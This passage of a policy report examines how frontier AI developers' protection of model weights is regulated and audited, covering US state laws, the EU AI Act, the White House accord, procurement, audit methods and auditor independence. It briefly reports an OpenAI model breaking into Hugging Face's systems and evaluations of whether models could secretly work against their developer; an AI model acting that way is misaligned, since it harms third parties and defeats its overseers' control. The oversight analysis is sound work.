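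No state sets a common level of security. One developer could write the two-approval rule into its framework while another writes only that it limits access to staff who need it, and one could aim for SL2 while another aims for SL4. Each must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, but none of the acts requires a particular standard. New York's wording is slightly stronger because it requires a developer to describe in detail how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" each one. A New York regulator might use that difference to reject an empty framework.

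The important legal change is that California law now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty if they don't. Earlier frameworks were voluntary, and developers could depart from them with little legal risk.

There is a good case for this design. When California passed its law in 2025, no finished standard for protecting frontier model weights existed, and NIST's overlays are still incomplete. To write one themselves, legislators would have had to settle technical questions on which RAND's experts disagreed. An article in the National Law Review adds that the companies have technical knowledge that regulators may lack. A framework can also change as fast as the technology does.

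The California Legislature found that not all developers were voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information. Publication also helps because customers and researchers can compare the companies' frameworks on the same ten subjects, and auditors can test each company against a written commitment.

The objection is that a company sets its own standard and then receives credit for meeting it. If a developer's framework required little, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even though the developer's security was poor.

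The laws also make precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a developer commits to ending every grant of access within 30 days, it breaks its framework when an engineer leaves one grant open for 31. If a rival promised only "appropriate access controls", it would be very hard to prove that it had broken its framework, even if it left access open for a year. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first developer to make its commitments vaguer.

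A developer can also lower its standard by amending the framework. It must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. It could drop the two-approval rule in January and announce the change in February. Public criticism might discourage this, but a developer under pressure from a competitor might go ahead anyway.

The early electricity rules are a warning because they too had legal force and left a crucial decision to each company. The argument for complete discretion will weaken as NIST and others finish their standards. States could then keep the frameworks for most subjects and add a common minimum for the few most important controls, starting with access to the weights. Developers could still promise more, but they could no longer avoid the basic duty by writing a vague framework.

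### Adequate protection under European law

The EU AI Act sets a standard that does not depend on what the developer promised. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission could therefore conclude that a developer had followed its own policy and still protected its model inadequately. An American state would have difficulty bringing that case under the framework duty alone.

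The European duty also covers more companies. The act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the computing-power threshold in the American state laws, and it has no revenue threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The act applies to all companies that place a model on the European market, wherever they are based.

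"Adequate" is too vague to test by itself, but the Code of Practice makes it more specific. A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to defining a security goal that specifies which attackers its measures should withstand. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects. RAND's levels are also based on the kind of attacker, but the Code does not assign companies a RAND level.

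An appendix to the Code lists measures for meeting the goal, such as keeping an internal register of every device and location that holds the weights. An auditor would need such a register to check the two-approval rule, because the rule covers every copy. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, much as companies can under the payment card standard. The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

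Signing the Code is voluntary, but the act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while companies that refuse to sign have to show by other means that their protection is adequate. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### What the White House accord leaves out

No comparable legal duty backs the accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In RAND's terms it is self-regulation, with internal, external and board-level checks that the companies have agreed to arrange. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

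The accord's wording is about what models do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. The companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. Cybersecurity here means the harm a model could do to someone else's computers. None of the four commitments mentions protecting model weights from theft. A developer could include weight security in its audit anyway, but an auditor could also give a good report under the accord to a company whose weights were easy to steal.

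The September text contained no dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to aim for an independent board committee to meet by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Because the minimum standards are internal, the companies again decide how demanding they are.

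A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company knowingly made a false claim that it had met the accord's standards, the Attorney General might be able to sue. But the company could openly leave the accord without breaking this rule.

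The signatories also accepted that turning the accord's steps into law may eventually make sense. The National Law Review article suggests that this may be the accord's main significance, since Congress could require the same checks and have regulators set minimum standards for them. Such a law would need a separate clause on the security of model weights, because the accord doesn't cover it.

### Security as a condition of defence contracts

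A government can use its purchasing contracts to demand more security than its laws require. American defence contractors already have to meet cybersecurity requirements, but these mainly protect government information that the contractors hold. They can easily fail to cover an AI developer's model weights, because the developer owns the weights and uses the same model to serve private customers.

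Congress began to address this in December 2025. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year directs the Pentagon to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover risks such as insiders, tampering, supply chain weaknesses and theft, and build on existing security schemes. The Pentagon is then supposed to write the requirements into its procurement rules. A developer is bound by them only when they appear in its contract.

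In May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The government's safeguards can protect a copy of a model that runs on such a network, but not the copies on the developer's own servers, which would be just as useful to a thief. A useful procurement condition would therefore have to cover every copy of the weights.

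For companies that value defence work highly, this would make procurement stronger than its "medium" rating suggests. Procurement would still not bind a developer that sells only to the public. A federal contract can also override a state duty, because California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

### Equivalent federal rules and pre-emption

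The states have left room for federal rules to replace some of their own. California and New York let their agencies accept a federal rule in place of the state's duty to report incidents. Illinois goes much further and applies this approach to its whole act. A developer there can comply to the extent that it meets the requirements of a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent.

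To qualify, a federal document must satisfy the following conditions:

- its requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to those of Illinois or stricter, though the reports need not go to the state;
- its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act;
- it requires independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting that are substantially equivalent to those of Illinois or stricter.

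A developer that chooses this route declares its choice to the state agency. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates Illinois law, so even federal guidance that is voluntary elsewhere could become binding on a company that opted in.

The conditions do not mention weight security, so a federal document that covered incidents and audits thoroughly but ignored weight theft might still qualify, unless the agency decided it was not a substantially equivalent way to reduce catastrophic risk. The agency could prevent this by treating weight security as part of equivalence from the start. The accord would not qualify as written, because it contains no duty to report incidents.

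A federal statute could satisfy Illinois's audit requirement if the audits it required were at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. One possible vehicle is the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so it is not binding.

The Trump administration wants federal policy to displace state AI laws altogether. This is called pre-emption, and it follows from the constitutional rule that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and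 make states with such laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

The order could not repeal a state statute by itself. The administration would need an act of Congress, a valid regulation under one, or a court ruling to do that. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes it as the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order. When Illinois followed, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

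The White House proposed a national framework for legislation in 2026. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises it as pre-empting state AI laws without creating new regulatory bodies, and lists it as not enacted as of July. Meanwhile, the administration has acted through orders and meetings. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

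In August, officials met the leading developers to clear up confusion about federal rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the government kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller companies. Independent auditors cannot test a company against rules they have not seen.

A federal task force may produce firmer requirements. Its charter reportedly includes considering whether AI developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, and it has 120 days to report to the president. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes Democratic critics, including Representative Lori Trahan, who said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

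Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable argument on weight security in particular, because defending against foreign intelligence services is a national task and federal agencies know far more about those services than a state emergency office does. One set of rules would also be cheaper to follow than fifty. But the objection to a patchwork of state laws is weaker here than in other areas of AI policy. The three states use the same thresholds and almost the same wording on weights, so a developer could write one framework for all of them. The main differences are in reporting deadlines, supervision and Illinois's audit.

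A federal statute that pre-empted the state laws would improve on all three if it set a common minimum for protecting weights. If it added no security duty, developers would again be free to abandon their published practices. California's act would not prevent this, since it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

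## Choosing how compliance will be checked

Once a rule is binding, someone has to decide what counts as proof of compliance. The choice of method can change the result, because a company may pass a review of its documents but fail a test of its systems.

### Six ways to check a rule

The cheapest way to check the two-approval rule is self-attestation, in which an executive signs a statement that the developer has complied. The regulator can hold the executive responsible if the statement is false, but it provides no evidence about who had access to the weights. The executive may also be sincerely mistaken, as Anthropic was when it overlooked its vendors' feedback platforms.

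In a desk audit, the company sends its policies and approval records to an auditor, who reads them off-site. The auditor can spot a missing policy, a badly designed control or an access approval dated after the access began. One team can review many companies this way. But the company chooses what to send, and the auditor can't tell whether the documents match the live systems.

An auditor who visits can watch the system reject a request that has only one approval, question the engineers and look for unlisted copies of the weights. On-site inspection takes much more time from both sides, and the company has to trust the visitors with sensitive information. A company that knows the date of the visit can also fix or hide problems beforehand.

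Automated monitoring covers the time between auditors' visits. A program could compare every new grant of access with the approval records and alert the auditor when an approval is missing. The main expense is building and maintaining the connections, after which each extra check costs little. But the program can check only the systems connected to it, and it may miss faults even there, as some of the payment card industry's approved scanners did. A certificate based on a faulty scan can be worse than none, since customers and regulators may stop looking for problems. Before a regulator accepts a monitoring tool, someone should run it on a system with planted faults and count how many it finds.

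In a penetration test, the company authorises skilled people to attack it. They might try to steal a decoy file stored in the same way as the weights. This comes closest to testing what RAND's security levels describe. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the testers may have had less time, skill or freedom to bribe and threaten people than a foreign intelligence service would. Good testers are also scarce, and their attacks can disrupt live systems.

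The last method is to require companies to report incidents and have the regulator make spot checks. This directs the regulator's limited time to places where something has already gone wrong, but it fails when companies don't notice an incident or don't know that they must report it. In the health care audits described below, 32 of 41 contractors told the auditors they had never had a breach of patient data, and many didn't understand they had any duty to report one. If a spy copied model weights without leaving a trace, the company wouldn't know to report it. Some spot checks should therefore be random, so that a company with no reported incidents can still expect a visit.

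These methods work best together. For mandatory government standards, Mitch and colleagues propose audits, in-person inspections, incident reports, quarterly risk reports, penetration tests by the government, and whistleblower protections. Their models for federal purchasing and industry certification rely on incident reports, regular vulnerability scans, and periodic audits by outside assessors.

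### What inspectors found in health care and defence

American health care and defence contracting both offer evidence of what happens when organisations must follow security rules but nobody routinely checks that they do. This evidence is an imperfect test of self-attestation because inspectors measured compliance with the rules, not whether signed statements were true.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires health care providers, insurers and their contractors to protect patients' electronic records. In 2012 the Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the act for the Department of Health and Human Services, carried out a first round of on-site audits. In 2016 and 2017 it tried cheaper desk audits of 166 health care organisations and 41 contractors. According to its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020), the office selected them at random, after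 sorting the health care organisations into categories such as hospitals and pharmacies. Each had ten business days to upload its documents, and the auditors rated its efforts from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no serious attempt to comply).

The auditors examined security at 63 of the 166 organisations. Of these, 54 (86 per cent) had not adequately analysed the risks to their records, and 59 (94 per cent) had not done enough to reduce them. The contractors did about as badly, with 83 per cent failing on risk analysis and 88 per cent on risk reduction. Some organisations submitted template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Others sent irrelevant documents, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage.

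These numbers partly measure record-keeping. Of the 56 organisations and contractors that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request for documents. The audits would have failed an organisation with good security but poor records, and could have passed one with good policies but weak systems. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* later found that the auditors had assessed only eight of HIPAA's 180 requirements, and that none of the eight concerned physical or technical safeguards. It concluded that the programme had not been effective at improving cybersecurity. In July 2026 the inspector general recorded its recommendation to add physical and technical safeguards to the audits as implemented.

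The Pentagon's inspector general had looked at far fewer organisations but tested their actual systems. Its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) concerns sensitive military information that is not classified. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17, for example because a contract had expired or the company held no such information on its own network. They assessed the remaining nine and one more from an earlier audit. They found weaknesses in the controls at nine of these ten contractors, and at the other they reported only on a security incident.

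Seven contractors allowed weak passwords, six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and eight had inadequate settings for locking accounts. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In their summary, the auditors reported that seven contractors did not enforce it, but in their detailed text they identified nine that did not use it on some or all workstations, although all nine had contracts requiring it. One contractor's system administrator said it was a financial hardship for small businesses, and another contractor thought its building was secure enough without it. A third switched it on during the audit.

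The auditors did not design their sample to support statistical estimates, so nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate for all 12,075 contractors. But the sample shows that a company can sign a contract with a clear security requirement and then decide for itself that the requirement is unnecessary. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for detecting this, and they did not always know which contractors held sensitive information.

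### The Pentagon's retreat from outside assessment

The Pentagon later created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' security. Its second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an outside firm's assessment. In July the Pentagon suspended that phase and kept only the self-assessments, as Wakeman reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open solicitations, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

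The Pentagon's main reason was cost. It cited estimates that certification cost a small business $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The two groups may have to meet different requirements, but if the figures are comparable, dropping the outside assessor saves only about a third, because most of the money goes on meeting the requirements and documenting them. Real prices may also be lower. The head of a five-person company told Congress in November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

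There were also too few assessors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, cites experts who wanted thousands when there were only around 100. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also criticized the assessments themselves for describing a company's security at only one moment.

More than half of those who responded to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the suspension, though many of them were contractors who would have had to pay. The Pentagon is still not relying entirely on companies' word, since SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that government staff will carry out some evaluations during the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force has since outlined short- and medium-term changes.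 The episode is good evidence that outside assessment is hard to impose on thousands of small firms at once, but it does not make self-assessments any more reliable.

The threat of punishment can make self-assessments somewhat more reliable. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related defence contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. It had alleged that they claimed payment while knowing they lacked required security controls, and that they submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not need to identify a cyberattack or data breach to bring the case. The settlement resolved the allegations without a trial, almost nine years after the alleged conduct began in January 2018. A penalty that late might still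 deter other companies, but it could not recover stolen model weights.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Outside audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading audits. These are separate from RAND's levels, which grade a company's protection, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Assumption about honesty |
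|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of one system; the company's written statements and a little internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities; document review; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; security documents, decision records, past incidents and samples of logs | Repeating some of the company's own tests; comparing policy with practice; checking that the models examined are the ones in use | The company is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are representative |
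| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | The company may conceal things, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering and short-notice access to buildings and staff | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers; attempts to defeat the checks themselves | The company may be using substantial resources to cheat |

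An AAL-1 auditor checking the two-approval rule would rely mostly on the company's policy and its own account of how the policy is followed. At AAL-2, the auditor would compare a sample of records with what staff say they do. This could expose carelessness, but a company that hid a second set of weights would probably go undetected. An AAL-3 auditor could follow grants of access as they happened and would detect most concealment, though perhaps not if someone had compromised the monitoring system or the chips. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other might cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need it to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

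They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. AAL-1 makes more sense as a minimum for safety than for security, because a few weeks of querying a model can reveal that it gives dangerous answers but not who can copy its weights. The minimum for weight security should be AAL-2.

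An obvious objection to audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. But the heaviest state duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of that. A small developer with a powerful model would find an audit harder to afford, and might need a narrower one or help with the cost.

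Companies may also fear that auditors will leak their secrets or become targets for spies. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on devices that the company monitors, and by dividing sensitive material among several teams. They also don't need access to every secret, since they can find out who had access to a model's weights without seeing the weights. The logs and network diagrams that auditors see could still help a thief, so auditors have to protect these records as carefully as the company does.

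The hardest objection is that thorough checks may not be feasible. Someone could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and to rule this out an auditor would have to prove that something did not happen. Brundage and colleagues accept that in early 2026 AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They propose that leading companies start trials of AAL-3 with existing methods. One is to place auditors permanently inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. That would be expensive and wouldn't work for a large industry, but there are few frontier developers.

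### Technical proof in place of trust

An auditor who watches a server reject an improper request must still trust the company not to change the software afterwards. Hardware attestation could reduce the need for that trust. When a server starts, a protected part of its hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software it loads. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one from the version they approved. Changing even one line of code would produce a different fingerprint.

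A company could use this to enforce the two-approval rule. It would encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to hardware that proved it was running the approved software, which would require two approvals. An administrator who installed a version without that requirement would not get the key.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is well written, so a flaw in the approved version would remain. It covers only the machines the auditor knows about, so every attested machine could pass even if someone had kept an unencrypted copy of the weights on another server. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has altered the chips, which is why AAL-4 includes taking some apart to look for tampering.

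Zero-knowledge proofs could reveal even less to the auditor, because they use cryptography to let a company prove a statement about private data without disclosing the data. A company might prove, for example, that every entry in an access log has two valid approvals while keeping the names and dates secret. The proof would not show that the log was complete. Researchers also need to make such proofs much more efficient before companies can use them at scale.

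Some of this technology already works on a small scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested PySyft, a system from the non-profit OpenMined, on Nvidia H100 chips. It lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but so far only with small models that are not in commercial use. Newer chips have weaknesses too, as the SL5 drafters found with Nvidia's Blackwell. For now, auditors can use attestation as extra evidence about particular servers, but not to verify a whole company.

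### Matching the method to the risk

A regulator should use the strongest practical method wherever a single failure could be catastrophic, and cheaper methods with some random inspections elsewhere. How much checking it can do depends on how many companies it supervises and how many qualified auditors are available.

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator could require a thorough audit of each one every year. The audit should reach at least AAL-2 and include on-site tests of access to the weights, with automated monitoring between visits. Penetration testers should imitate the attackers the company says it can withstand. A signed statement or a desk audit is enough for controls where a lapse would do little harm, such as deadlines for staff training. A smaller developer whose model is just as dangerous needs the same tests of access to the weights, but the rest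 of its audit could be lighter.

If hundreds of companies came under the rules, the regulator could not inspect them all in this depth. Each company could instead submit a signed statement, and the regulator could do desk audits on a random sample. It would reserve inspections for companies with the most dangerous models or recent incidents, and for a few others picked at random.

Before setting a deadline, the regulator should estimate how many days of work the audits will take and check whether there are enough auditors to finish in time. The Pentagon had far too few assessors. Some agencies bypassed the federal programme for authorising cloud services because it was slow, and AI companies might similarly ignore an approval process that took too long.

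When auditors are scarce, the regulator should have them check fewer things before it lets them check less carefully. Lyndon Lattie, the head of the five-person company, made a similar argument to Congress about defence contractors. He wanted the Pentagon to identify more clearly which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay for assessments, and he opposed lowering the standard. An AI regulator with too few auditors could start with access to the weights and add the other subjects as more auditors become available.

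## Appointing auditors and organising board oversight

An audit needs qualified outsiders to conduct it and insiders with enough authority to act on the result. The White House accord divides the work among four layers: the staff who operate the controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and concerns how models behave, but the same structure would suit protecting model weights. Banks and listed companies already use versions of this structure, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

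### The accord's four layers

The table applies each layer to the two-approval rule for access to weights. The tasks follow the accord's wording, which The Western Journal quotes. The dates are those the six signatories agreed with the government's AI task force on 3 December 2026, as Stan lists them.

| Layer | Task under the accord | The two-approval rule as an example | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
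| Operating controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Engineers run the system that rejects a request with only one approval | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Staff outside the security department compare live permissions with approval records every month | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
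| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | An outside firm draws its own sample and watches a live test | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all the others and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Directors learn of every unapproved grant and decide whether work can continue | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

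The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably test them against. A newly hired auditor may be tempted to help write those standards. If it did, it would later be assessing its own work. The commitment on boards is weaker than the others. In the White House statement that Reuters quotes, the companies only "will aim to have" a committee meet by the end of January.

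The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could satisfy it by having its models tested, without an audit in the ordinary sense. The December statement, however, mentions only an auditor.

The accord also makes the internal team responsible for checking the controls and ensuring that the company repairs them. If the team makes the repairs itself, it will later be testing its own work. It would be safer for the owner of each control to repair it and for the internal team to retest it.

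The head of that team should report to the board committee, and the professional standards for internal auditors recommend a similar arrangement. In the draft requirement above, the chief information security officer owns the two-approval rule. If the internal team reported to that officer, it would have to report the officer's failures to the officer. The committee should therefore decide on the head's appointment, pay and dismissal.

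### The evaluators named so far

At least two signatories have named outside evaluators. Anthropic announced its choices on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI presented its assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

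| Company | Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models | Assess and publish on the company's risks, with access similar to an employee's |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture | Test models and their safeguards, and assess whether models behave as intended |
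| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training |

None of these assignments, as the companies describe them, focuses on protecting weights from theft. Apollo's work is relevant to security, but it concerns possible attacks by the model itself rather than by spies. Both companies could meet the December deadline without any outsider having examined who can copy their weights. To have that examined, they would need to broaden an existing assignment or hire a separate security auditor.

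An assessor's independence also depends on the terms of appointment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics have made similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its published protocols include sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

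A developer has good reason to vet members of the audit team, because every auditor with inside access is another person who could steal something. It should judge candidates against written security criteria and tell the board committee about every rejection. Otherwise it could exclude a researcher for being a known critic and call it a security decision.

Payment creates another conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it may value good relations with a leading developer regardless of the evaluation fee.

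### A shortage of auditors

METR works for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has six employees inside Anthropic. Apollo is also sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An evaluator with several clients can compare them, but any blind spot in its methods will affect its work for all of them.

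"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell compared the team with groups of resident examiners at large banks, and predicted that it would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Companies like Krell's may benefit from demand for larger audits, but a recent case supports his concern. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

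A six-person team could still do a good audit of a narrow subject. Checking every route to the weights is a smaller task than assessing all the risks of a company's models, and much of the work needs only ordinary security skills, which are more common than expertise in model behaviour.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, several hundred times the minimum estimate of $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. But the partnership is for evaluating models and their safeguards, so it may add few people who can audit the security of model weights.

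Politics could also narrow the choice of auditors. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials distrusted the groups best suited to this work because of their ideology. Many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. An auditor could be biased against a developer because of strong views about AI, or in its favour because it depends on the developer's fees. Precise requirements and recorded evidence help with both problems because they let others check the auditor's conclusion.

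### The Illinois audit clause

The accord does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor. Illinois has gone further with an act that requires large frontier developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor examines compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the duty to describe and follow practices for securing unreleased weights.

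The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, an official version from before the governor signed it. The law firm Cooley describes the same main requirements in its July 2026 summary of the signed act . The Illinois clause sets these conditions:

- neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other;
- the developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results;
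- the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models;
- the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also list everyone who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed. With the names public, a reader could discover that someone on the team had worked for the developer the year before. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, which puts their own reputation at risk.

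The clause still leaves the developer and its auditor a lot of freedom. It calls for expertise in the safety of frontier models but does not mention information security. A firm with excellent model testers but nobody who could inspect a data centre might qualify. The legislature could fix this by requiring both kinds of expertise.

The clause also names no body to license auditors, inspect their work or exclude bad auditors. The developer decides whether a candidate is competent, and the state may not learn who did the audit until it receives the report.

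Because the developer chooses the auditor, the ban on payment by results does not remove the auditor's financial incentive to be lenient. The developer cannot pay more for a favourable report, but it can decline to rehire the auditor after an unfavourable one, and the auditor could then lose years of fees.

The clause doesn't require the auditor to rotate either. Frequent changes would be wasteful while qualified firms are scarce, since each new firm would need months to learn the developer's systems. American law on company accounts offers a compromise by letting an accounting firm keep a client indefinitely but requiring the lead audit partner to step aside after five years. The same rule would let an AI audit firm keep its knowledge of a developer while a new partner took over the judgements.

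"Financial interest" needs a definition too. Owning shares clearly counts, but a consulting contract might not. A firm that designed a developer's access controls could argue that it is only a former supplier, and then audit its own design. US law bars accountants from providing certain services to the public companies they audit, including bookkeeping and designing financial information systems. An equivalent list for AI would include designing security controls, running the developer's internal audit and reselling its models.

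The reference to auditing standards is the vaguest part. In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the accounting profession's rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and document it, but not how to tell whether model weights are secure. Accountants use separate standards for SOC 2, a common report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. An Illinois auditor might use those standards, an international one or its own reading of "best practices".

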